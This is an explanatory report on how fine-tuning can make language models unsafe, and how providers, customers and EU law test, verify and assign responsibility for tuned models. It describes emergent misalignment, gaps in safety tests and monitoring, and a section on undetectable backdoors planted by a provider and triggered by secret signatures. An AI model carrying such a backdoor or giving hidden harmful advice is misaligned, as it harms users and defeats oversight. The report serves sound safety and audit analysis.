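The penalty is lowest at *w* = (3 + *λ*)/(1 + *λ*), so the weight ends at 3 when *λ* = 0, 2 when *λ* = 1, and 1.5 when *λ* = 3. If the model stops refusing dangerous requests once the weight exceeds 2.5, then *λ* = 1 preserves the refusals, but the model learns only half of what the customer wanted. Real methods vary this idea. LDIFS restricts changes in the model's internal activity instead of its weights. Lisa alternates between the customer's examples and safety examples, and limits how far the weights drift in each phase.

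Ham and colleagues compared several methods on Llama3-8B, an open-weight model from Meta, using 1,000 training examples of school mathematics. They measured how often the tuned model gave harmful answers to 1,000 harmful prompts when the training file was clean and when 10% of its examples were harmful.

| Method | Harmful answers, clean file | Harmful answers, 10% harmful file | Maths accuracy, 10% harmful file |
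|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tuning | 2.2% | 16.2% | 39.9% |
| Ordinary tuning after filtering | 1.8% | 1.9% | 42.5% |
| Mixing in 1,000 safety examples | 0.9% | 2.0% | 47.9% |
| Lisa | 1.4% | 5.3% | 38.9% |
| LDIFS | 1.0% | 4.1% | 16.7% |
| Ham and colleagues' method | 0.9% | 1.0% | 49.0% |

LDIFS restricted movement too tightly, and few customers would pay for a model that had learned so little. Mixing did well on both measures, but that row does not isolate the effect of the safety examples, because Ham and colleagues applied mixing to a raw model with no earlier safety training, whereas ordinary tuning started from a safety-trained one. Their own method also starts from the raw model. It uses a second, safety-trained model to filter the file and to supply the refusals that the first model learns to imitate. A cloud host that has only the developer's finished model could not use this method.

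These safeguards help most when the file contains harmful examples. With a clean file like the insurer's, the model gave harmful answers only 2.2% of the time after ordinary tuning, so the safeguards had little to prevent. The test also measures how a model responds to harmful prompts, not whether it gives sound advice about mould. Dubiński and colleagues' experiments are another reason for caution, because mixing helpful conversations into a file of insecure code left misalignment that the standard questions did not reveal.

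Amazon offers mixing in Nova Forge, its service for customising its Nova models. In a sample recipe in AWS's *Supervised Fine-Tuning*, half of the examples come from the customer and half from Amazon, and 1% of Amazon's half concerns responsible AI. If the insurer's 6,000 replies made up half the mix, only about 60 of the 12,000 examples would be about safety. Ham and colleagues used as many safety examples as customer examples.

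A finished Nova model has already had safety training, so it may need fewer such examples. But AWS advises customers who also want good general performance to start from an earlier version of the model. It says elsewhere in the guide that safety training comes in the last stage of training. An insurer that followed this advice would rely heavily on those 60 examples unless it raised their share.

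### Tests before release

After training, a provider can test the tuned model, which should catch some problems that weren't visible in the training file. OpenAI and Microsoft do this automatically and block models that fail. OpenAI describes its test in *Supervised fine-tuning*, and Microsoft describes its test in the same guide as its data screening. AWS and Google document tests that the customer can choose to run. Google Cloud describes its optional evaluation in *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning*. Its sample code for the evaluation scores fluency, so a confident but dangerous answer could easily pass.

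| Provider | Test | Pass criterion | What the customer learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Answers in 13 safety categories | Preset threshold for each category | Which categories failed |
| Microsoft, for GPT-4o and related models | Simulated conversations, scored for four types of harm | Preset rate that the customer cannot change | Which types of harm were too frequent |
| AWS, for Nova Forge | Benchmarks on rejecting harmful or incorrect content | Customer decides | Scores for the base and tuned models |
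| Google, for Gemini | Optional evaluation with a metric the customer selects | Customer decides | The evaluation results |

A compulsory test is a useful precaution because a careless customer cannot skip it. It also catches some failures whatever their cause, including mistakes in the provider's own training software. But the insurer's assistant could probably have passed either OpenAI's compulsory test or Microsoft's, because a well-meant but dangerous cleaning tip does not clearly belong to any category they cover. OpenAI's categories include hate, violence, sexual content, propaganda, instructions for illegal acts or self-harm, and "advice", which covers guidance that violates OpenAI's policies. Microsoft tests for the same four types of harm as in its data screening.

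AWS has the most relevant category, since its benchmarks cover incorrect as well as harmful content. It also acknowledges that customisation can affect safety and says it uses a training method designed to limit that effect. But AWS makes customers responsible for testing the whole application on representative data and deciding whether the results are good enough, so the insurer would have to know that the data should include household hazards.

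The customer learns little about how close a model came to failing. OpenAI's guide gives neither the thresholds nor the number of test prompts. Microsoft keeps only the result, deployable or not deployable, and does not store the training data in connection with the tests. This protects the customer's privacy, but in a later dispute the insurer could not use Microsoft's records to show whether its model had passed easily or narrowly.

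The test can also change. In the forum thread *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, an OpenAI customer reported that a dataset that had produced a passing model now produced a failing one with the same settings and random seed. A reply said that OpenAI had rolled out an update to prevent the problem and that new jobs should work. The customer could not have told from the test result alone whether the model or the test was at fault.

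OpenAI's test will soon matter less because OpenAI plans to shut down tuned versions of GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini on 14 January 2027, eight days after it stops letting customers start new fine-tuning jobs. Its guide also tells customers to run their own evaluations, but the company has scheduled its evaluation tool for shutdown on 30 November 2026 and directs customers to another product, Promptfoo. Microsoft announced that from April 2026 it would be the only provider of fine-tuning for GPT-4o, and it plans to keep tuned versions running until 31 March 2027.

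### How much a clean test result can prove

Suppose the developer had gone further and run 3,000 independent tests of the claims assistant without finding a single dangerous answer. If the true rate of dangerous answers is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰. That chance falls to 5% when

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/3000) ≈ 0.001

The developer can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below about 0.1%. Dividing 3 by the number of tests is a quick way to get the same answer. At a rate of 0.1%, an assistant that handled a million requests a month would give about 1,000 dangerous answers each month.

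| Tests without a failure | 95% upper bound on failure rate | Failures this allows per million requests |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

The bound is an upper limit, so the true rate could be zero. But ruling out rare failures takes many tests. If the developer divided its 3,000 tests equally among 13 categories, each would get about 230, and the bound for any one category would rise to 1.3%.

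A pass threshold that tolerates some failures weakens the result further. If a model could pass with 30 failures in 3,000 tests, the upper bound on its failure rate would be about 1.4%, or 14,000 failures in a million requests. Scoring errors also weaken the result. If the judge detected only nine in ten dangerous answers, the upper bound for a run with no recorded failures would rise from 0.1% to 0.11%. If it never detected dangerous cleaning advice, the tests would not measure how often the model gives it.

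The calculation also assumes that the tests are a random sample of real use, which a general safety test is not. Suppose 1% of policyholders' questions concern household hazards, and the assistant answers 10% of those dangerously. Its overall failure rate is then 0.1%, or 1,000 dangerous answers in a million. A test with no questions about household hazards would find none of them, however many questions it contained.

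Real conversations differ from tests in other ways. The policyholder asked about mould after discussing her stolen car, and Dubiński and colleagues found that some misalignment appears only when the conversation resembles the training data. The insurer may add its own instructions and documents after the provider finishes testing, and users' questions change with the seasons. Testing 3,000 versions of the same question also gives less evidence than 3,000 independent tests, because the model may handle all of them well for the same reason.

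Choosing better test questions can help more than adding more of them. If the assistant answers 10% of household hazard questions dangerously, asking 30 such questions has a 96% chance of exposing the problem (1 − 0.9³⁰), while asking 3,000 questions on other subjects has no chance. But the developer knew about the assistant only from a file of claims letters, so it had little reason to ask about household hazards.

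The developer could narrow this gap with little effort by asking each customer to describe its users and the subjects they are likely to raise. It could also use Li and colleagues' measure of distance to pick test questions that are close to the training data.

### Monitoring the model in use

Once the assistant is in use, the provider's machines process every question and answer, so monitoring can cover cases the tests left out. Providers can also filter the answers. Google Cloud's *Safety and content filters* describes such filters as a barrier that does not directly influence the model's behaviour. Blocking one dangerous answer therefore does not make the model less likely to produce another.

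Google Cloud runs automated classifiers to detect abuse of its AI services. For most of its own models, Google may log a customer's prompts for up to 90 days if the classifiers find suspicious activity, and may have authorised employees review them. Customers with a Google Cloud Master Agreement, a contract separate from the standard online terms, are exempt from this logging by default. Large companies are more likely to negotiate such contracts, so an assistant with many users may get less scrutiny than one with few users.

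Amazon keeps even less for customised Nova models. According to *Deployment of Amazon Nova Forge Models in Amazon SageMaker Inference abuse detection*, AWS's classifiers may check both questions and answers, but no employee reviews this text and the service does not store it. AWS does keep measurements from the classifiers and uses them to look for repeated violations. If the injured policyholder complained three months later, AWS would have no copy of her conversation, and the investigation would depend on the insurer's records.

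These promises have a good purpose, since claims letters can contain medical histories and bank details, but they are also partly a choice. For Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, Google Cloud stores questions and answers for up to 30 days and requires customers to share them with Anthropic. AWS also stores them for up to 30 days, but *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, in the edition for AWS's European cloud, states that AWS does not share stored data with the models' developers. The developer of the same model can therefore see possible abuse on one host but not on the other. Neither rule is specific to tuned models, but a developer whose model another company hosts and tunes could lack access in the same way.

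Even full access would not guarantee that the provider noticed the advice about mould. Abuse monitoring is mainly a search for customers who break the rules, and neither the insurer nor the policyholder had done so. False alarms would also add to the work of review. Suppose the assistant has 10,000 conversations a month, of which ten include dangerous advice, and a classifier catches all ten but also wrongly flags 1% of the rest. A reviewer would have to read about 110 flagged conversations to find the ten. This would be easier for the insurer's claims staff than for the provider's reviewers, because claims staff would know at once that a claims assistant should not recommend cleaning products.

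### What the developer of an open-weight model can do

If the insurer downloads an open-weight model and trains it on rented machines, the developer sees none of this and may never learn that the tuned model exists. The developer can act only before it releases the weights.

The provider can publish how its model behaved after tuning on standard datasets. It can also try to make the model more resistant to damage from a customer's tuning, for example by simulating that tuning during its own safety training and adjusting the weights so that the simulated tuning does less damage. Ham and colleagues tested three methods meant to make a model resistant in advance, and the table compares them with ordinary tuning of the same model.

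| Method | Harmful answers, 10% harmful file | Harmful answers, 30% harmful file | Maths accuracy, 10% harmful file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tuning | 16.2% | 57.3% | 39.9% |
| RepNoise | 29.9% | 67.0% | 37.0% |
| Vaccine | 5.4% | 35.0% | 23.2% |
| Booster | 5.9% | 65.1% | 44.0% |

RepNoise made the results worse in this experiment, and Vaccine helped but greatly reduced accuracy. Booster looked excellent when 10% of the file was harmful but gave no protection at 30%. A developer that released a model with any of these methods could fairly claim to have taken a precaution, but it could not promise customers that the model would stay safe after they fine-tuned it. With open weights, any further checking is up to the customer.

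## What the customer can check

The insurer needs to know whether the developer ran the training job as agreed, on the right file and base model, and whether the resulting claims assistant is safe for policyholders to use. Proof of the first does not establish the second, because a job that ran exactly as agreed can still produce a model that gives dangerous advice.

### What a hosted job shows the customer

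On a hosted service, the customer sees mostly what it supplied itself and what the provider chooses to report.

| Item | Can the customer inspect it? |
|---|---|
| Training file and chosen settings | Yes |
| Training curves | Yes, as the provider reports them |
| Answers from the tuned model | Yes |
| Answers from the base model | Yes, until the provider retires it |
| Weights of either model | Usually not |
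| The developer's original training data and safety training | Usually only a published summary |
| The code that ran the job | Usually not |

A training curve plots the penalty on the customer's examples during training. If the penalty falls, the model is learning to imitate the claims letters. If it rises on examples that the insurer held back from training, the model is probably memorising the file. The curve does not measure refusals or answers about household chemicals.

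The insurer can also read its own training file, but this may reveal little. *From Data to Behavior* (2026) tested whether checks of the training data could predict unintended behaviour. In one test on Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, the rate of such behaviour after training was 63.4%. Checks based on keywords and on meaning both predicted 0%. The paper's own method predicted 23.2%, which was much too low but would have raised an alarm. The paper tested this method on open-weight models, and the customer of a hosted service would probably have to ask the provider to run it.

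### Audit reports

Cloud customers often rely on a SOC 2 report, in which an independent accountant examines a provider's controls against criteria set by the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. Every SOC 2 report covers security, and the provider can add availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. For a Type 1 report, the accountant assesses the design of the controls on a particular date, while for a Type 2 report, the accountant also tests whether they worked over several months.

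The accountant might check that former employees lost their access promptly, or that engineers reviewed changes to the training software. These checks are useful to the insurer because its letters contain medical and financial details, and an intruder who edited the file could change the model. But the accountant does not test the claims assistant, which may not even have existed during the audit period.

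Processing integrity, which sounds closer to what the insurer wants, concerns whether a system processes data completely and accurately. A fine-tuning job could meet that standard by reading all 6,000 replies, making the agreed number of passes and storing the right model, and still produce an assistant that gives dangerous advice. A SOC 2 report, if the contract entitles the insurer to one, is therefore evidence about the provider's controls but not about the model's behaviour.

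### Comparing the base and tuned models

A hosted customer's best way to check behaviour on its own is to give the base and tuned models the same prompts and compare the answers. The insurer should include questions about claims, questions unrelated to its business, and conversations that move from one to the other, because some misalignment appears only in contexts that resemble the training data. It should also save the base model's answers, because it can't generate more once the provider retires that model.

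The insurer needs more answers to detect a smaller change. The table assumes that the base model gives dangerous answers to 1% of questions on a subject. It shows roughly how many answers the insurer needs from each model for an 80% chance of detecting an increase, at the usual 5% significance threshold.

| Rate in the tuned model | Answers needed from each model |
|---|---|
| 10% | 100 |
| 3% | 770 |
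| 2% | 2,300 |

To detect a rise from 1% to 3% on each of 20 subjects, the insurer would need 30,800 answers in total. At 300 tokens (pieces of words) per answer and an assumed price of $10 per million tokens, they would cost about $92. Reading them at one minute each would take the claims staff over 500 hours, so the insurer would probably have another model screen them first. With 20 subjects and a 5% significance threshold, the insurer should also expect about one false alarm even if tuning had changed nothing.

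*Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that automates much of this work by comparing the two models' answers, proposing plain-language descriptions of the differences, and testing each description statistically. The system reliably found changes the researchers had deliberately introduced, and it didn't report false differences when the prompts didn't elicit the changed behaviour. However, it can find only problems that its prompts elicit.

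Even suitable prompts can fail to reveal subtle changes. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) compared two automated methods, and both detected the harmful advice of a Qwen model with emergent misalignment. Neither detected that a tuned Gemma model had learned to assume its user was female. Both instead reported a real side effect of the training, that the model's answers had become shorter and less detailed.

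Token probabilities can reveal more than finished answers do. *Diff Mining* (2026) ranks the tokens whose scores change most between the base and tuned models, and finds signs of what the model learned in tuning, even in unrelated text. Hosted services usually return probabilities for only a few of the most likely tokens, if any, so this method is easier to use on an open-weight model.

Comparing the fine-tuned model with the base model also shows only what changed, so it would miss dangerous advice that the base model already gave. Someone still has to judge whether the answers are safe.

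### Rechecking the training with AFTUNE

None of these checks would show that the provider had skipped half the training or started from a cheaper model. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents AFTUNE, a system designed to detect such cheating without revealing the weights to the customer.

A language model computes in layers, each passing numbers to the next. AFTUNE treats a fine-tuning job as a grid of layers and training steps and divides it into blocks, such as four layers by eight steps. The provider stores the numbers that cross each block's edges and the weights at its start and end. The provider then sends the customer a *hash* of each stored item, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the item.

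After training, the customer chooses some blocks to check. A *trusted execution environment*, a protected area of a processor that the machine's owner cannot read or alter, loads each block's stored numbers and confirms that they match the hashes. It then repeats the block's calculations and compares the results, allowing for small rounding differences. The customer learns only whether each block passed.

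The hashes are useful even though the provider computes them itself. Each block's inputs are its neighbours' outputs, so the blocks form a chain that starts from the customer's own file and a hash of the base model. The provider must publish the base model's hash before the two companies agree on a job, and must commit to the other hashes before it knows which blocks the customer will check.

Jin and colleagues calculated the chance of catching several kinds of cheating when tuning Llama-3.1-8B on 2,048 examples.

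| What the provider does | What the customer checks | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| Skips half the training steps | 5% of blocks, at random | 99.3% |
| Replaces all layers at one step | 20% of blocks, at random | 87.3% |
| Poisons 10% of the examples | 20% of blocks, at random | 35.9% |
| Poisons 10% of the examples | 10% of the blocks where examples enter | 97.8% |
| Alters 10% of the weights at one step | 50% of blocks, at random | 50.0% |

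Skipped steps leave traces throughout the grid, so a few random checks are enough to find them. A small change to the weights may affect only one or two blocks, so the customer would have to check every block to be sure of finding it. Poisoned examples have to enter through the input blocks, so the customer is much more likely to find them by checking those blocks.

Recording slowed training by 11% to 36% on the two language models tested, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-14B. Switching to AdamW, the more popular of the two training methods, raised the overhead on Llama from 21% to 33% with the same block size. When Jin and colleagues trained only a LoRA adapter on Llama, the overhead was 16% to 17%, but the records for 2,048 examples still took up about 115 gigabytes. At that rate, the records for the insurer's 6,000 replies would take up about 340 gigabytes for each pass through the file.

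AFTUNE can also check that an answer came from the tuned model, which adds 4% to 15% to response time on the language models. However, in bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format, ordinary rounding differences are large enough to hide deliberate tampering, so Jin and colleagues recommend 32-bit numbers as the minimum for this check. They note that a provider would have little time to calculate such an attack while a user waits, but they treat this as a practical obstacle rather than a guarantee.

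A customer cannot adopt AFTUNE without the provider, which has to record the job and make the protected processor available. The customer also has to trust that processor. If the insurer's developer had used AFTUNE, every block would presumably have passed, because nobody had tampered with the training that may have produced the advice about mould.

### Hardware attestation and cryptographic proofs

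Another approach is to run the entire job inside protected hardware. In a process called *attestation*, the hardware measures the software it has loaded and signs a statement about it, which a customer can verify with the manufacturer's help. Jin and colleagues considered this impractical for large models. In their test, training a small image model inside a protected processor took 211 seconds instead of 6.8. Newer graphics chips (GPUs), which do most of the computation in AI training, also have a protected mode, which allows attestation with much less slowdown.

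Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three open-weight models on an NVIDIA H100 chip with a protected Intel processor in *PAL\*M*. The signed record contains hashes of the base model, the training file, the settings and the tuned model. Producing it added at most 2.27% to the training time. That figure excludes any time added by protected mode, because the comparison runs also used it. The guarantee depends on Intel's and NVIDIA's hardware working as intended, and it does not cover physical attacks on the machine.

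Estimates of how much protected mode slows computation vary widely. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, report that it slowed training on eight chips by 10% to 13%, and by 24% with an 8-bit number format. When running a finished model, they measured a performance loss of 1% to 3% with well-configured software and 30% to 40% with standard software. They work for Confidential.ai, a vendor in this field, but academic researchers have also found small losses. Chrapek and Copik (2025), in *Confidential LLM Inference*, measured a loss of 4% to 8% on H100 chips. *EnclaveX* (2026), by contrast, reports a loss of 35% to 63% on an H200. Software configuration may explain much of the difference, so a customer should ask for measurements from the provider's own system.

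With cryptographic proofs, the customer doesn't have to trust a chip manufacturer. A *zero-knowledge proof* convinces a customer that a calculation was correct without revealing the secret numbers in it, such as the weights. Proving every training step this way is very slow. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier system, Kaizen, that needs 882 seconds per step for an image model with only 10.1 million weights. Three passes through the insurer's file in batches of 16 would take 1,125 steps. At Kaizen's speed, proving those steps would take more than 11 days even for that small model, and a language model with 8 billion weights is about 800 times larger.

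Liang and colleagues therefore prove only the finished model's score on a test, not how the model was trained. An auditor chooses the test text after the provider has committed to a fixed set of weights, so the provider cannot train the model to pass it. The provider then runs the model on the text and proves that the score is correct. For 512 tokens of text, Liang and colleagues estimate that the proof takes 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights, and 131 seconds for 13 billion. They added up times measured for the main components on artificial data, so a complete proof could take longer. At 131 seconds each, 1,000 such tests would take about 36 hours.

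| Method | What it establishes | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|
| AFTUNE (Jin and colleagues) | Sampled parts of the training followed the agreement | 11–36% more training time on language models |
| Attested tuning (Chantasantitam and colleagues) | The named file, settings and base model produced the tuned model | Up to 2.27%, plus the cost of protected mode |
| Kaizen | Each training step was correct | 882 seconds per step on a small image model |
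| zkLLMPoT (Liang and colleagues) | A fixed model achieved a stated score on the auditor's text | 41–131 seconds per 512 tokens |

Chantasantitam and colleagues can also attest a test score, with up to about 11% overhead in their experiments. Unlike a proof of training, an attested or proven score is evidence about the resulting model, but it is only as informative as the test. Liang and colleagues warn against reading their certificate as a broader guarantee of safety.

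### The limit on detecting planted behaviour

A malicious provider could plant a *backdoor*, which is behaviour that appears only when the input contains a secret trigger. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that in some settings no practical test can find one.

"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" gives the example of a bank that pays another company to train a model for approving loans. The company can build in a check for a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce. An applicant who buys a signature hides it in unimportant digits of the application, and the model approves the loan. The bank could test the model for years without finding an application that it treats differently from a model without the check, because finding one would amount to forging a signature.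 The proof covers any classifier that the bank can only query. It assumes that the signature scheme is secure and that the bank's computing power is limited.

A customer with the full weights is in a stronger position, and the 2022 result is much narrower for this customer. It covers two simple kinds of network with a single layer of random features, and it rests on the assumption that certain mathematical problems are hard. In this attack, the company trains the network on the agreed data with the agreed algorithm and tampers only with the random numbers used in training. A proof that the algorithm ran correctly would therefore miss the backdoor unless it also covered the random numbers. A customer can reduce this risk by supplying the random numbers itself.

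Later work extends the limit, but not yet practically to ordinary language models. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) uses *obfuscation*, a cryptographic method that makes a program unreadable without changing what it does. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) notes that the strong form of obfuscation this requires is still impractical. Other researchers have built backdoors directly into language models. Nobody can trigger these backdoors without the key, but *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) points out that someone with the weights might still detect them.

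*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) goes further for a class of deep networks, proving that even an inspector with unlimited computing power could barely tell a network with a backdoor from one without. The backdoor lets its owner change any input substantially while barely changing the output, which could help someone evade a detection system. The proof requires a first layer of fixed random numbers that compresses the input, and later layers that neither magnify nor shrink differences too much. Standard language models do not have this design.

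Other results favour the customer. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers an attacker who can plant a backdoor only through the labels on training examples. A defender who has the weights and as many labelled examples of the trigger as the attacker used can repeat the attacker's training to reconstruct the rule that activates the backdoor. The proof does not show how to obtain those examples, and it does not apply to a provider that edits the weights directly.

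It may be possible to remove a backdoor without finding it. Suppose a program adds numbers correctly except on some secret inputs. To compute *x* + *y*, a user can pick a random number *u*, have the program compute *x* + *u* and *y* − *u*, and then have it add the two answers. The secret inputs are unlikely to come up, and repeating the process with new random numbers makes an error even less likely. In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) prove that similar methods work when the correct answers follow certain simple mathematical patterns, which advice to policyholders does not.

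These limits apply when someone deliberately hides a behaviour. Emergent misalignment is accidental, so nobody has designed it to evade tests, and a customer that asks the right questions has a reasonable chance of finding it.

### What open weights add

An insurer that downloads an open-weight model and trains it on rented machines runs the job itself, so it does not need AFTUNE to learn what happened during tuning. It can also keep the base model indefinitely, compare full token probabilities, and use Li and colleagues' measure to find the questions closest to its training data.

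The customer can also search the weights for backdoors. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, identified part of the trigger phrase in all 14 ordinary backdoors without running the model. The two models tested were small, and the method's overall ranking failed when an attacker had trained the model to evade it. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes a scanner that detected 36 of 41 models with backdoors and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. With so few clean models, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 20%. The scanner may also miss triggers that depend on context.

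The weights do not include a record of how the developer trained them. A few developers publish their training data, but most release only the finished model and a general description. The insurer could find that its base model gives bad advice about cleaning products without knowing whether the developer's safety training had covered the subject or whether an earlier round of tuning had damaged that training.

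## How the law treats a company that modifies a model

The policyholder who mixed the two cleaning products has no contract with the developer, so the developer's agreement with the insurer about testing does not bind her. The law has default rules for people in her position. Regulations such as the EU AI Act impose duties on companies and let public authorities fine them, while liability rules decide who owes an injured person compensation. The two use different tests for when a customer that tunes a model becomes its legal maker, so the insurer could count as the maker under one but not the other.

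### The EU AI Act's one-third rule

The AI Act places its duties for general-purpose models on the *provider*, which it defines as the company that develops such a model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name. The provider must document the model, give information about it to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content.

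The Act recognises that fine-tuning can create a new model, but it does not specify when the company that did the tuning becomes the new model's legal provider. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the company becomes the provider only if its changes significantly alter the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, meaning the large-scale risks specific to the most advanced models. The Commission's indicator of a significant change is *training compute*, the number of arithmetic operations that training requires. A change counts as significant if the tuning uses more than a third of the original model's training compute.

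Developers often keep that figure secret. If a customer cannot know or estimate it, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations when the original model counts as posing systemic risk, and a third of 10²³ when it does not.

The insurer is nowhere near any of these limits. Training takes roughly six operations per weight for each token. If each claims letter and its reply come to 550 tokens, three passes through the 6,000 pairs amount to about 10 million tokens. For a model with 70 billion weights, the job needs about

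6 × 70 billion × 10 million = 4.2 × 10¹⁸ operations.

| What the insurer knows about the original model | Threshold (operations) | Threshold divided by the insurer's compute |
|---|---|---|
| It poses systemic risk, compute unknown | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | About 800,000 |
| It has 70 billion weights and saw 15 trillion tokens | 2.1 × 10²⁴ | 500,000 |
| It poses no systemic risk, compute unknown | 3.3 × 10²² | About 8,000 |

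When the customer trains the whole model and knows the original figure, the number of weights cancels out and the test compares only tokens. If the developer used 15 trillion tokens, the customer would have to train on more than 5 trillion to meet it, or about 9 billion claims letters with their replies.

The Commission expects few customers to cross the threshold at present and describes the rule as mainly forward-looking. Those that do would have to document only their own changes and training data. A customer that tunes a model with systemic risk would also have to notify the Commission and assess and reduce the tuned model's risks.

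The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission bases its enforcement on them, and since 2 August 2026 it has been able to fine legal providers of general-purpose models. The amendments that the EU adopted in July 2026 did not change the Act's definitions of "provider" and "general-purpose AI model". The European Commission's *General FAQ* gives the same one-third figure and notes that most fine-tuning will fall below it.

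### Whether compute is a sound proxy

A few thousand bad examples can change a model's behaviour on unrelated subjects, and training on them takes a tiny fraction of the compute in the table. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) argues more generally that compute thresholds miss changes that increase risk but need little compute, such as a small amount of fine-tuning to remove safeguards, and that a company can stop training just below the limit.

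A lower threshold would not solve the problem, because compute is a poor measure of what the examples teach. In the insecure-code experiments, the secure and insecure files needed about the same amount of training but had very different effects. The underlying legal test is also a poor fit, because it is based on generality, capabilities and systemic risk. An assistant that starts recommending toxic mixtures has gained no capability and may be no more general than before. The insurer's tuned model could therefore become much more dangerous to policyholders without changing in any way the test clearly covers.

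The Commission admits that compute is an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities, but argues that companies can estimate it fairly easily. The insurer could do so before training begins. A test based on behaviour would require every customer to evaluate its model just to find out whether the law applied. The duties are also mostly paperwork, and a public summary of 6,000 claims letters would not have helped the policyholder. These are reasonable grounds for using the threshold to decide who files documents, but they do not show that tuning below it is safe.

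Control of the weights might be a better guide for hosted fine-tuning. In a footnote, the Commission leaves open whether the original provider or the customer modifies a model, and suggests that control of the weights may be an important factor when tuning happens through an online interface. On a hosted service, the developer holds the tuned weights. If that makes the developer the modifier, the compute threshold no longer matters. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) explains that tuning by the original provider or on its behalf never creates a new model. The tuned model would remain part of the original, and the developer's existing duties would still cover it.

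*On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* also considers control of the weights as a test. This test would not cover customers who tune through an interface, but the original developer is presumably better able to reduce the risk there. The footnote is harder to apply when a cloud host tunes another company's model, because the host may control the tuned weights without having designed the base model or chosen the tuning examples.

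A customer below the compute threshold can still have duties for its *AI system*, the finished assistant, which the Act regulates separately from the model inside it. The Act's definition of an AI system draws on the OECD's definitions, and *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) finds that successive versions of those definitions have blurred the line between model and system. That could make it harder to decide which company owes which duty.

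### Article 25 and high-risk systems

The AI Act imposes its strictest duties on systems it classifies as high-risk. Under Article 25, a customer becomes the legal provider of a high-risk system in any of these cases:

- It puts its own name on a high-risk system that is already on the market.
- It substantially modifies such a system, which remains high-risk.
- It changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk.

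A *substantial modification* is a change that the original provider did not plan for in its initial assessment, and that either affects whether the system meets the Act's requirements or changes the purpose for which the provider assessed it. The definition does not depend on compute, so even a short training job could qualify. If the original developer planned for tuning in its assessment, that tuning is not a substantial modification, and the developer could remain the legal provider.

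The insurer's assistant is probably not high-risk. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes assessing risk and setting prices for individuals in life and health insurance, but not answering letters about stolen cars. If the insurer adapted the same model to set health premiums, it would become the legal provider of a high-risk system and would need to test the system, document it and manage its risks.

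The company that first sold the system would then stop being its legal provider, but it would still have to help the new one. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, specifies that the original provider must, where relevant, supply technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give the new provider targeted access for testing and validation. A hosted customer lacks much of this today. The amendments also make failure to cooperate punishable under the Act's middle tier of fines, which for large companies can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

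The original provider can avoid the duty by clearly specifying that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. A sentence in the terms of service might be enough. An insurer that ignored it would have all the duties of a legal provider without any right to this help.

A separate rule requires the legal provider of a high-risk system and any company that supplies a component, such as the AI model, to agree in writing on the information, access and assistance that the supplier will give. Suppliers of free, open-source tools are exempt, but developers of general-purpose models are not, even if they release the weights. It is unclear how this would work for an insurer that downloads an open-weight model without contacting the developer. The licence might count as the agreement, but few licences require the developer to provide assistance.

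None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the amendments moved the date to 2 December 2027 for uses on the Act's own list, such as pricing health insurance, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety laws already regulate. High-risk systems in use before these dates mostly stay outside the rules until someone significantly changes their design. A company that retrains its model every year therefore needs to know whether tuning counts as such a change, and the amendments leave this unclear. The Commission still has to issue guidelines on Article 25, which could settle the point.

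### The EU Product Liability Directive

The AI Act gives the policyholder no compensation, and the Commission's guidelines expressly do not apply to liability law. Staying below the compute threshold therefore does not protect the insurer from a claim.

Her claim might instead rest on Directive 2024/2853, which replaces a product liability law from 1985. It covers products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for EU countries to write it into national law. Liability is strict, so she would have to prove a defect, an injury and a causal link between them, but not that anyone was careless. Software counts as a product even if the customer only uses it over the internet, and the directive's introduction treats companies that develop AI systems as manufacturers.

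If the insurer put the assistant into service before the deadline, the 1985 law still applies, and lawyers have long disagreed about whether that law covers software. But a substantial modification counts as putting a new product on the market, so retraining the assistant in 2027 could bring it under the new directive.

The policyholder could pursue more than one company. Anyone who develops a product, sells it under their own name or develops it for their own use counts as a manufacturer, so an insurer that builds an assistant and offers it under its brand is one. The maker of a defective component is also liable if the component made the finished product defective, so the developer could be liable for the base model. The developer would have a defence if it could show that the defect came from the design of the insurer's product or from instructions the insurer gave.

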